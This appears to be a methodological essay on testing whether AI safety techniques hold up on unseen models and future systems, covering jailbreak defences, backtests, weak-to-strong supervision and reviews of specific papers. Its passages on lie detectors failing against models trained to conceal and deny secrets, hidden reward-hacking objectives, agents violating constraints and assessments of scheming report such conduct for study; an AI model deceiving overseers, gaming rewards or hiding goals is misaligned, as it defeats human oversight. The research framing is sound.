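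The technical post is more likely to be right, since it names the method, describes it in detail and gives pseudocode. If it is right, neither account reports a trial of the 0.97 method on a production model, so the disappointing result isn't evidence that the method would fail on one.

EM posterior also helps to explain the disappointment. It treats the teacher's labels as unreliable and corrects them using the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers response A and is right 70% of the time on examples like this one, whichever response is better. If the untrained student gives A only a 10% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives

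(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21,

so the method now favours B. If the student is undecided at 50%, the result is 0.7, and the student trains on much the same label that the teacher gave. The method then repeats the correction twice, using the partly trained student's predictions.

On the production data, Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between responses, so the method had little information for correcting labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the model's real preferences. They only asked it to answer "A" or "B" in a single token, and didn't try letting it reason first. They also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from one trial that changed the model, the data and the training system together.

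The student's initial opinion mattered in two of the failures, on code and on Sonnet 4. A more useful claim might be that such methods work when the untrained student already does fairly well on the task. Anyone could check that condition before training, but the narrower claim comes from these failures, so it needs to be tested on new models and tasks.

### How much five or ten successes prove

The calculation for a clean run of conversations works for models too. If a recipe succeeds on all m test models, and the results are independent, the 95% lower limit for s, the share of models in the claim on which it works, is given by

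s = 0.05^(1/m).

| Models tested | Lower limit if all succeed | Lower limit if all but one succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 7 | 65% | 48% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% |

A recipe that succeeds on all five held-out models may work on every model in the claim, but the test can't rule out that it fails on almost half of them. Supporting a claim that it works on 90% of models takes 29 successes in a row, and few safety papers test that many models.

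The formula assumes that the models are independent, but the jailbreak team's seven test models come from four families. If the method always works on either all the models in a family or none of them, the seven successes count as four, and the lower limit drops from 65% to 47%.

Models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points to the agreement and a shared architecture about 8, but unrelated models of average accuracy still agreed far more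 often than chance. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimation and found that the errors of different models correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. Pairs from the same family weren't distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Holding out a family therefore doesn't guarantee an independent test.

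These studies concern wrong answers, and models that make the same factual mistakes don't necessarily respond in the same way to safety training. The correlation between a safety method's results on different models is unknown. Under the correction for related conversations, if results on any two models had a correlation of 0.1, ten models would count as about five, and ten successes would give a lower limit of 57%. With a correlation of 0.3, the ten models would count as fewer than three, and the limit would be 33%.

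Random selection avoids much of this difficulty. If the team draws ten models at random from its list of 40 and the recipe works on all ten, it can be 95% confident that the recipe works on at least 31 of the 40. This holds however closely the models are related, because the calculation relies only on the randomness of the draw. Wadoux and colleagues applied the same reasoning to maps. But the conclusion covers only the 40 models on the list, and if 25 belong to one family, the result will mostly describe that family. The guarantee also doesn't apply when teams choose models because they are popular or fit on their hardware, as they tend to do.

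Testing only a few models also makes failures hard to explain. *IatroBench* (2026) tested whether models with more intensive safety training scored higher on a measure related to withholding clinical information. With five models, the rank correlation had to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant. It was 0.10, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85, so the test ruled out very little. If a jailbreak method failed on two of seven models, a team that blamed those models' size or age would have just as little evidence.

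Method claims are still worth making despite such wide limits, because they help practitioners decide which of twenty published defences to try first. A defence that worked on nine of ten held-out models is a better first choice than one that has only been shown to work on the model its inventors tuned it on. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* recommends that practitioners evaluate each defence on their own target model instead of assuming it will carry over, which is sound advice for anyone about to release a product.

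### Studies that held out families

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test defences on families that had no part in development, though usually on very few of them. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) describes safety training for models that read images. Its main experiments covered four models from two families. The researchers then trained two models from other families with the same settings and only 60 images each. The success rate of an image-based jailbreak fell from 37.0% to 7.2% on Gemma 3 and from 49.8% to 17.6% on Llama 3.2 Vision. Both results would meet the jailbreak team's standard of halving the success rate. The paper suggests that the mechanism isn't tied to any architecture or model size, but two successes out of two give a lower limit of only 22% for the share of families on which the method works.

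*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selected combinations of defences on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and tested three of them on two newer closed models. These combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100%, but raised the false alarm rate on harmless requests from zero to between 1% and 8%. This is encouraging evidence too, but it again comes from only two models, neither of them open.

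*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) has the most thorough rotation of families. Kim and Han wanted probes that work on a new model without labelled examples from it. They ran the same 300 reference prompts through every model, then described each test prompt by how closely its activations resembled those of each reference prompt, which gives 300 numbers that are comparable across models. They trained probes on four families, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each family had been the holdout. The probes had to sort prompts into ten categories, such as harmful requests, maths or sycophancy, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Separate probes had to tell positive from negative examples within each category.

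| Family held out | Accuracy across ten categories | Average AUC within categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 83% | 0.93 |
| Qwen | 86% | 0.95 |
| Mistral | 84% | 0.96 |
| Phi | 80% | 0.95 |
| Gemma | 16% | 0.74 |

Suppose a team had tested every family except Gemma. The four AUC values are so similar that a standard prediction assuming normally distributed results would put the next family above 0.91 with 95% confidence. Gemma scored 0.74. Four successes out of four give a lower limit of 47% on the success rate across families, which looks pessimistic given those four scores but allows for a family like Gemma.

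The abstract reports averages of 0.83 and 0.95 for the four model families on which the method worked, which it identifies as a cluster. With Gemma included, the averages are 0.70 and 0.90. Kim and Han disclose the exception, and they have some independent grounds for treating Gemma separately, because the internal directions for the ten categories were much less similar between Gemma and the other families (0.19 on average) than among those four (0.79). Still, they decided to separate Gemma after seeing the results.

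It is unclear why the probes failed. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 behaved unlike other models internally, and they point out that its developers trained it to imitate another model. That may be the cause, but neither study tested it.

The rotation may also leak information from the held-out model. For each model, Kim and Han read activations from the layer where its category directions best matched those of the other families. Finding that layer appears to require labelled examples from the held-out model, which the method isn't supposed to need. The effect may be small, since the match was similar across a wide range of middle layers. Choosing the layer by a fixed rule, such as halfway through the model, would prevent this leak.

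In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They refitted the three that needed training for each model, so the claim is about the method for building a detector, not any single detector. When a prompt induced the models to lie, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

The researchers then trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. When the original models were prompted to lie, the three trained detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the models trained to lie, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the models were lying.

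They also instructed untrained models to hide the user's gender. Two of the trained detectors did poorly on these models too, which suggests that this kind of secret was hard for them to detect whether the model was trained or instructed to keep it. The third, which uses the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", still scored 0.85, so its drop on the trained models probably came from the training.

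The study supports a broad claim about detecting lies that a prompt induces, although Cooney and colleagues didn't test any detector against a model trained to evade it. Its evidence on trained lying is much narrower, because the 13 models trained to lie all descend from two closely related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They are therefore closer to one observation than to thirteen as evidence of whether detectors fail on trained liars in general.

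## Testing the claim that a technique will hold for future systems

The jailbreak team also wants to claim that its recipe will still halve jailbreak success on open chat models released up to 18 months after it freezes the recipe. The team can't sample models that don't exist yet, so it has to test on something else and argue that the result will carry over.

Four kinds of test can stand in for the missing sample, and each depends on an assumption about the future.

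| Stand-in | What the team tests | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | A recipe built only from older material, on newer models | The coming period will change models in much the same way as the past period did |
| Size trend | The recipe on models of increasing size | Future models will differ from today's as large models differ from small ones |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A weaker model supervising or training a stronger one | The weaker model's mistakes resemble those people will make with models that outperform them |
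| Purpose-built misbehaving model | The technique on a model deliberately trained to have the failure | The implanted failure resembles one that would arise on its own |

Nobody can confirm these assumptions in advance, but past models give some idea of how often they hold.

### Running a backtest

In a backtest, a team develops a method using only what existed at some past date, then applies it to models that came later. No published backtest of a safety technique seems to follow every step below, so this procedure for the jailbreak team is a proposal.

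1. State the period that the claim covers, which is 18 months.
2. Choose a cut-off date at least that far back, such as 1 January 2025.
3. Gather the models, jailbreaks, benchmarks, papers and grading tools that were public on that date.
4. Develop the recipe with nothing else, and log where each idea came from.
5. Freeze the recipe, the rule for choosing its settings and the pass mark.
6. List the open chat models released around the end of the period, here July to September 2026, and draw the test models at random.
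7. Test each model with and without the recipe, against jailbreaks from before the cut-off and, separately, against jailbreaks published since.
8. Report every result by release date, including models on which the recipe wouldn't run.
9. Repeat the exercise from a different cut-off date.

If the technique stops old jailbreaks on new models but doesn't stop new jailbreaks, it fails because the attacks have changed. If it stops neither, the models have probably changed in a way that makes it less effective.

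### How later models leak into development

Step 4 is the hardest to follow because researchers already know what happened after the cut-off. A researcher in 2026 knows which ideas from 2024 turned out well and will tend to try those first. Hindsight can also bias the choice of technique. A defence from 2024 that people still discuss in 2026 probably kept working, so backtesting only famous defences makes defences look more durable than they are. The team can reduce this bias by listing all the defences published before the cut-off and testing a random sample.

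AI research agents can also draw on later work. The agents in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026, and searched the web before each proposal. If they ran a backtest with a 2025 cut-off, they could look up what worked later. Turning off web search may do little harm. In single runs of each condition for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues detected no loss from turning it off, but removing the initial literature review lowered the headroom closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. A backtest would therefore need a literature review limited to papers from before the cut-off.

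Even without web access, an agent may draw on later papers that were in its training data. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) checks for this kind of exposure by sorting models by whether their training data could have included each version of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Models whose training data plausibly included version 2.0 generally scored higher on tasks for that version than models trained too early to include it, though scores in the exposed group ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. The jailbreak team could sort its research agents the same way and use only those whose training ended before the cut-off. These agents would be weaker researchers, so the backtest might underestimate what today's agents could produce.

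Later models can also influence a recipe through the tools used to develop it. If a 2026 model writes the refusals that the recipe trains on, or grades the attempts during development, the recipe no longer relies only on what was available in 2024.

Information can also flow the other way, because developers may have trained newer models on the jailbreaks in the team's development set. This is less of a problem, since developers will probably do the same with future models. It does lower the jailbreaks' success rate before the recipe is applied, which is one reason to test every model with and without the recipe.

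Waiting avoids all these leaks. The team can freeze its recipe today, deposit a copy with an outsider and apply it to each new model as it appears. The full answer will take 18 months, but the team will have partial results after three or six months.

### How much past generations differed

The closest published work to a backtest is a comparison in *SINGED* (2026), which examines whether AI agents cause forbidden side effects while producing correct output. On new tasks of a familiar kind, a procedure called compare-all led to such effects in 4 of 108 trials, compared with 22 of 108 for an alternative procedure. The researchers also ran compare-all with the same agent software on two releases of one model. MiniMax M2.5 failed in 17 of 18 trials and MiniMax M3 in none of 18, so results from either release alone would have been a poor guide to how the procedure worked on the other. M3 had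 only four failures under the alternative procedure, so most of the change probably came from the model.

The two MiniMax models came out less than four months apart and had similar capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. M2.5 scores 146.8 and M3 scores 147.8, a difference well within the margin of error. A small step in capability can therefore come with a large change in safety behaviour.

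Models also do not reliably become safer with each release. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares an older and a newer model from each of nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The measured rate of misbehaviour fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. Some of these changes may be noise, and the paper most emphasises the increases in the Grok and GPT families. The comparison concerns the models' own behaviour and not a technique applied to them, but it still gives a team reason to doubt that the next generation will continue the direction of the last.

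A technique can also fail because models lose a property it relies on. For example, some monitors check a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than its predecessor's. A team whose technique relies on such a property should measure it on each new release and name it as a condition in the claim.

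The number of past periods limits what backtests can prove. Open chat models have been common only since about early 2023, which leaves room for two non-overlapping 18-month periods. If the recipe passes in both, the formula for successes on m models gives a 95% lower limit of 22% for the share of such periods in which it would pass. Testing fifty models per period would make each result more precise but would not add a third period. A six-month claim could be tested on seven periods, and seven passes would give a lower limit of 65%. The team might do better to claim six months and renew the claim twice a year.

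Periods of equal length can also contain different amounts of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Eighteen months of progress is therefore about 12 points at the earlier rate and about 22 at the later one. A backtest should report its distance in points as well as months, since an 18-month test that ended in early 2024 covered only about half the progress required to support the team's claim.

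### Extending a trend over model size

Large models are available today, so a team can test its recipe at several sizes and extend the line. In an invented example, the recipe removes 90% of successful jailbreaks at 1 billion parameters and 80% at 10 billion. If the decline continues at the same rate for each tenfold increase in size,

share removed = 90 − 10 × log₁₀(size in billions).

The share removed would stay above 50% until models reached 10 trillion parameters. But if the share actually falls 15 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, it reaches 50% at about 460 billion. At 14 billion parameters, the size of the largest model the team tested, the two trend lines differ by only about six points. Sampling error in a test with 150 prompts could hide much of that difference.

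The effect may not change steadily with model size. *PRISM* (2026) takes an intervention from smaller models and applies it to larger ones, changing their activations to reduce unsafe actions when they use tools. Violations fell by 7.65 percentage points in a model with 14 billion parameters and by 35.15 points in one with 70 billion. For a model with 27 billion, the tuning procedure selected no intervention strength, so there was nothing to apply. Each model came from a different family, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of family. The reduction for the largest model also depended on the AI judge, ranging from 12.38 to 38.62 points.

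Future models will differ from today's in more than size. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the start of a harmful course of action, as if they had already begun it, and records how often they decline to continue. Release date predicted the results better than size. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined about 91% of the time, compared with about 76% for the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came out 16 days earlier. The paper suggests that Haiku had more recent safety training. If larger models usually declined more often, a trend fitted to size alone would have predicted the wrong order for these two models.

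A team could instead extend the trend over capability or release date, but it can't tell from the available models which of the two matters. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether 60 models keep to a position when a user pushes back. Newer models generally held out better, but they were also generally more capable. Among the 54 models with both a capability score and a release date, the two had a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. For a small model released next year, the two trends could give quite different predictions.

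The same study includes a trend that broke. Anthropic's models from the 4.5 generation onwards had held their position in every test conversation until Claude Opus 5.5, which gave way in both runs of a conversation about dropping out of university and in one run of another. With two runs per conversation, this could be chance. But a team extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted no failures.

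### Using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) introduced the weak-to-strong set-up used in the April 2026 study and its measure, the performance gap recovered. The weak model represents people, and the stronger one represents a future system that outperforms them. Researchers can compare the result with correct answers, which people supervising a future system would lack.

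The analogy between a weak model supervising a strong one and people supervising future models could fail in two ways. A weak model's mistakes may be easier for a strong model to detect than people's mistakes will be for a future model. Current models have also been trained on a great deal of text by people who are good at the tasks being tested, so weak supervision may only need to bring out abilities the models already have. A future model working on problems no person has solved would have no such text to train on.

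The August 2026 study includes a more realistic version, in which the weaker model did the research as well as the supervising. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data for it but not propose new training methods. It had to reduce all ten alignment failures together. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one failure significantly worse, increased unnecessary refusals or made the model more aware of being tested.

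Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, while published alignment recipes for open models have used roughly 300,000 to over 1.4 million preference comparisons.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri audit score throughout, so the 65% is not a holdout result and is probably inflated. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the released model's training had to cover much more than these ten failures.

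Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters for a claim about future systems, because a laboratory might align a checkpoint early and then train it for months to be a better programmer. Anthropic could test this by continuing the checkpoint's training as usual and then auditing it again with scenarios that outsiders had written and kept sealed.

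### Turning a capability gap into time

The experiment is a holdout for future systems only if Opus 4.8 was ahead of Sonnet 5, and it matters by how much. Chen and colleagues give index scores of 156 for Sonnet 5 and 158 for Opus 4.8. To convert a gap into time, divide it by the yearly rate of progress:

months of progress = 12 × gap in points / points per year.

At 15 points a year, a two-point gap is about seven weeks. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 and scores 1.86 points apart, which also works out to about seven weeks.

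Even the order of the two models is uncertain. Each score has a margin of error of two points or more. If the errors are independent, Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from about a month behind Sonnet 5 to more than four months ahead. Sonnet 5, the supposedly weaker trainer, also came out a month after Opus 4.8. And Epoch AI scored the released Opus 4.8, not the early checkpoint, which may have been less capable.

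The jailbreak team's claim covers 18 months, or 21 points at the current rate. Twenty-one points is slightly more than the distance from OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic could get close to that distance by giving the same checkpoint to older trainers.

| Model doing the training | Index score | Points below Opus 4.8 | Months of frontier progress |
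|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 15.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 23.4 | 20.1 |

If the results got steadily worse down the table, Anthropic would learn roughly how large the gap can be before the approach fails. But older models are also worse at research, which could produce the same decline. To separate the two causes, Anthropic could also have each trainer treat a checkpoint at its own level. If a trainer succeeds there but fails on Opus 4.8, the gap is the cause.

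The conversion only describes distance. It uses the rate of progress for the best models, which may differ from the rate for small open models. As the MiniMax example shows, behaviour can also change completely across a one-point gap.

### Training a model to misbehave

Some failures that people worry about in future systems, such as a model hiding a goal from its developers, are rare or absent in current ones. To test techniques against such a failure, researchers train a model to have it. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Because the researchers know what they implanted, they can check whether a technique finds or removes it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a reward-hacking objective that other researchers had hidden in a model.

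The implanted failure can be unrealistically easy to detect. *AuditBench* describes models that freely confess as poor approximations of concealed misalignment, so it trains its models to resist direct questions and varies how strongly they resist. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's activations that help an auditor work out what the training was for. A technique that relies on those traces would do well on the model organism but might find nothing in a model that developed the same failure during ordinary training.

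Results can also depend on how the researchers implanted the failure. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that results from studying a model's internals depend "strongly and unpredictably" on the training recipe. It recommends checking how natural a model organism's activations and written reasoning look, as well as how often it misbehaves. A success on one model organism should therefore count as one observation. A team could implant the same failure with six different recipes, develop its technique on three of the resulting models, and hold out the other three for testing.

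Model organisms are more convincing when they expose a danger than when they support a claim of safety. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses models with four kinds of implanted misbehaviour, including sycophancy and reliance on misleading cues. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt, can reinforce misaligned tendencies that the model already has. This is a reason for caution even if the implanted tendencies are somewhat artificial, because it shows a way the technique can backfire. A claim that the technique is safe would need model organisms that closely resemble the real failure.

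### Failures that nobody has seen yet

All four stand-ins require a team to know which failure to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a forecaster on past generations. It would predict the failures of generation N + 1 from the information available about generation N, and researchers would backtest it by scoring its predictions against what happened.

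In related work, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from the training data, before training begins, whether a model will become misaligned. It finds that leading language models are not naturally good at this. When the researchers removed the examples a forecast had flagged, the resulting models looked less misaligned on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in Petri audits. For now, forecasts can help evaluators choose additional things to test, but they can't replace testing.

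### The case for going one step at a time

Perhaps a technique doesn't have to last 18 months. Some researchers hope to align each generation with help from the one before. They start with a model they have good reason to trust and use it to study and align a slightly stronger successor. If the evidence is good enough, they use the successor to help with the next one. No step has to cross a large gap, so a seven-week gap like the one in the Opus 4.8 experiment might be the right distance to test.

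Supporters add that a new model is weaker than its predecessor for much of its training, so the predecessor can supervise it during that time. They also expect most failures to be visible and correctable before a model becomes powerful enough to do irreversible damage.

The chance that every step succeeds falls as the number of steps grows, and eighteen months contain about 11 steps of seven weeks. If each step independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 11 succeed is 0.95^11, or about 57%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Supporters can reply that the steps aren't independent, because a later model may catch a mistake that an earlier one missed, but a later model might also inherit the mistake and pass it on.

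People also disagree about whether the steps stay the same size. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained a fairly steady number of points each year. But the length of the tasks that models can complete has been growing exponentially, so on that scale each step is larger than the last. The argument depends on how much harder each new model is to supervise than the last, which neither scale measures.

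### Correlated evidence and overconfidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the step-by-step plan could fail even if every research agent is honest. At each step, somebody has to combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They fear that this estimate will look convincing but be badly wrong.

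They argue that individual studies in alignment research involve many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the next real model. If researchers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or rely on arguments that no person can follow.

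The other part concerns how the studies fit together, and it applies even when each study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an unnoticed assumption. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, they divide the odds of scheming by 2^10, or 1,024, and the probability falls to about 0.1%.

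Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the reassuring results just as readily as a safe one. The papers then multiply the odds of scheming by

0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the probability is about 9%, over ninety times as high. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

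The jailbreak team faces a smaller version of this problem if its technique passes a backtest, a size-trend test, a weak-to-strong test and a test on model organisms. If the same AI judge graded all four, or if all four used models that reason openly before they act, one mistaken assumption could undermine all the results. The team should list what its tests have in common and vary as many of those features as it can.

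Bowkis and colleagues rely on argument rather than measurement, and they don't estimate how large the hidden correlations are. They acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses, but they expect automation to make errors harder to find. Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by working on failures that benchmarks can score, and they accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. But no benchmark can score the judgment that a good Petri result on this model means the next model will be safe. The two papers therefore conflict less over what the agents achieved than over how much of the remaining work resembles it.

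### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of the step-by-step plan should count a series of successful steps, each checked with sealed audits, as evidence for it, and as stronger evidence if the approach still worked with gaps of six or twelve months. They should count it against the plan if a trusted model approved a successor that later turned out to have a serious failure, especially one the trusted model shared.

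Bowkis and colleagues argue that a run of successes would not be enough, because the audits that judged each step a success could share a flaw. They want tests in which somebody knows the right answer. In one proposal, non-experts and agents work on problems that an expert can check. In another, agents tackle research questions whose answers appeared after the agents' training cutoff. They also suggest asking agents to predict sets of correlated events, and having a red team hide errors in a collection of research papers for others to find. Good results would show that agents can reliably judge and combine evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt.

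Both sides could learn from a backtest of the assessments themselves. For each of many past model releases, researchers would give an agent only what was known beforehand, ask it how likely the new model was to be safer than the old one, and compare its probabilities with what happened. On the nine product families, an assessor who had been 90% confident of improvement every time would have been right in only five cases. The archive contains no model that was better at research than the people assessing it. The nearest available substitute for that case is the test with non-experts, in which experts can still mark the answers.

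## Checking a published claim against its holdout

The jailbreak team can write its claim first and then build a holdout to match, but a reviewer receives the claim and the results together and has to check whether the holdout matches the claim. This check has four steps.

1. Find the widest claim in the title and abstract, and write down which models, inputs and period it covers.
2. List what the researchers held out, one axis at a time.
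3. Find every choice the researchers made after seeing scores on the holdout.
4. Write down the widest claim that the evidence supports, and compare it with the first one.

The abstract is the place to start because it tends to have the strongest wording. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly journal articles stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts and conclusions tended to be rated higher than discussions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

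For the second step, a reviewer can fill in a declaration form from the methods section, though some rows may stay empty. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The reviewer can ask the researchers about an empty row, and until they answer, the claim shouldn't extend along that axis.

The third step covers more than training. Researchers can also use holdout scores to choose a method, its settings, when to stop training, or which benchmarks to report.

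In the fourth step, the reviewer should judge each part of the claim separately. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which describes a system for detecting exaggeration in papers, calls a claim partially overstated when the evidence supports some parts of it and other parts go beyond the evidence. In a common case described in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a study provides strong evidence that an intervention had an effect but weak evidence that the effect carries over to other models.

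### A3, Anthropic's safety-finetuning agent

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that repairs safety failures in language models. It starts from one example of bad behaviour and proposes "hypotheses", categories of prompts likely to trigger the same behaviour. For each hypothesis it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless counterparts. A second agent then fine-tunes the target model, adjusting the settings and the mix of data over 30 rounds.

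According to the summary, A3 "automatically mitigates safety failures in Large Language Models" and outperforms simpler methods and other models on targeted safety tests. The broadest reading of this claim is that the method works for language models and safety failures in general.

| Axis | What the researchers held out | Gap between the test and the widest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Category of prompt | About 10% of the hypotheses | The same agent produced these and the training hypotheses |
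| Source of prompts | One public benchmark for sycophancy and one for political neutrality | No outside benchmark for jailbreaks |
| Target model | Llama-3.1-8B, for sycophancy only | Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Kind of failure | None beyond sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several techniques | The claim covers safety failures in general |

Zhang and colleagues call the withheld hypotheses out of distribution. The agent that splits the data can set aside the most complicated or unusual ones, so this is a harder test than withholding random prompts. But each new hypothesis makes at most two changes to an earlier one, and most of the earlier ones end up in training, so a withheld hypothesis may be that close to something the model trained on. The withheld set is also small. Ten iterations with five or six hypotheses each produce 50 to 60, and a tenth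 of them would supply only 100 to 120 harmful prompts.

One comparison suggests that the out-of-distribution prompts weren't harder than the validation prompts, which came from the training hypotheses. After fine-tuning with a simpler method, jailbreaks succeeded on 12.7% of the out-of-distribution prompts and 19% of the validation prompts.

The treated Qwen model failed on 5.3% of the harmful out-of-distribution sycophancy prompts. On the outside benchmark, its sycophancy score fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. The two tests measure different things, so the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% doesn't show how much worse the model does on new prompts. The outside benchmark is still the better evidence about prompts that A3 didn't write, and 26 points is a substantial improvement. The political neutrality score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%, and scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed.

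The 30 rounds of tuning used the validation set, so scores on that set are development scores. Zhang and colleagues report out-of-distribution results for the rounds that did best on validation. This is sound practice if the tuning agent never saw the out-of-distribution results. The code is public, so a reviewer can check what the agent's experiment log contained.

The treated Qwen model was less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on the same generated tests, but only the Qwen model had been trained on prompts from that generator. Its lead shows that targeted training worked on the targeted prompts, but it doesn't show that a small Qwen model is generally less sycophantic than either of the others.

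On Llama, A3 lowered the sycophancy failure rate by just over 2%. The agent had used 85% of its training budget on ordinary data to keep the model from losing other abilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less impressive, and they recommend mixing safety data into a model's general training instead of adding it afterwards.

The evidence supports a narrower claim. A3 reduced three failures in one Qwen model on prompts from its own generator, and for two of them the improvement carried over to an outside benchmark. The only evidence for other models is a small improvement on one failure in one Llama model. To support the wider claim, the researchers could freeze the whole pipeline, run it on several more model families, and add a jailbreak benchmark that somebody else wrote.

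### OpenAI's beneficial-RL paper

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries out responses and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some domains improves behaviour in others. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health and law, to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The researchers replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual RL data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the trait being tested. A baseline model started from the same point and received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

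| Domains in the added 5% | Evaluations | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 53, built independently of the training data | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 |

The abstract claims that training on health alone brings broad improvements elsewhere, "including reduced reward hacking, deception, and general misalignment". It ends with the wider claim that RL of this kind can produce models "more robustly aligned with human flourishing".

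The first two items in the list have good support. After the health-only training, the score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The third item has weaker support, because the score on the evaluation named "misalignment" rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, with a p-value of 0.27, so chance could easily explain the difference. However, a related set of alignment questions showed a significant gain, from 0.940 to 0.983.

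This holdout is much farther out than A3's withheld hypotheses. The health-only experiment changes the domain, the task format and the graders, and it tests different kinds of failure. But the traits may be closer than they look. A conversation that rewards honesty about a medical study and a test of deception in code could both depend on a general tendency to be honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues treat this possibility as part of their hypothesis and acknowledge that their experiments don't settle what should count as truly out of distribution.

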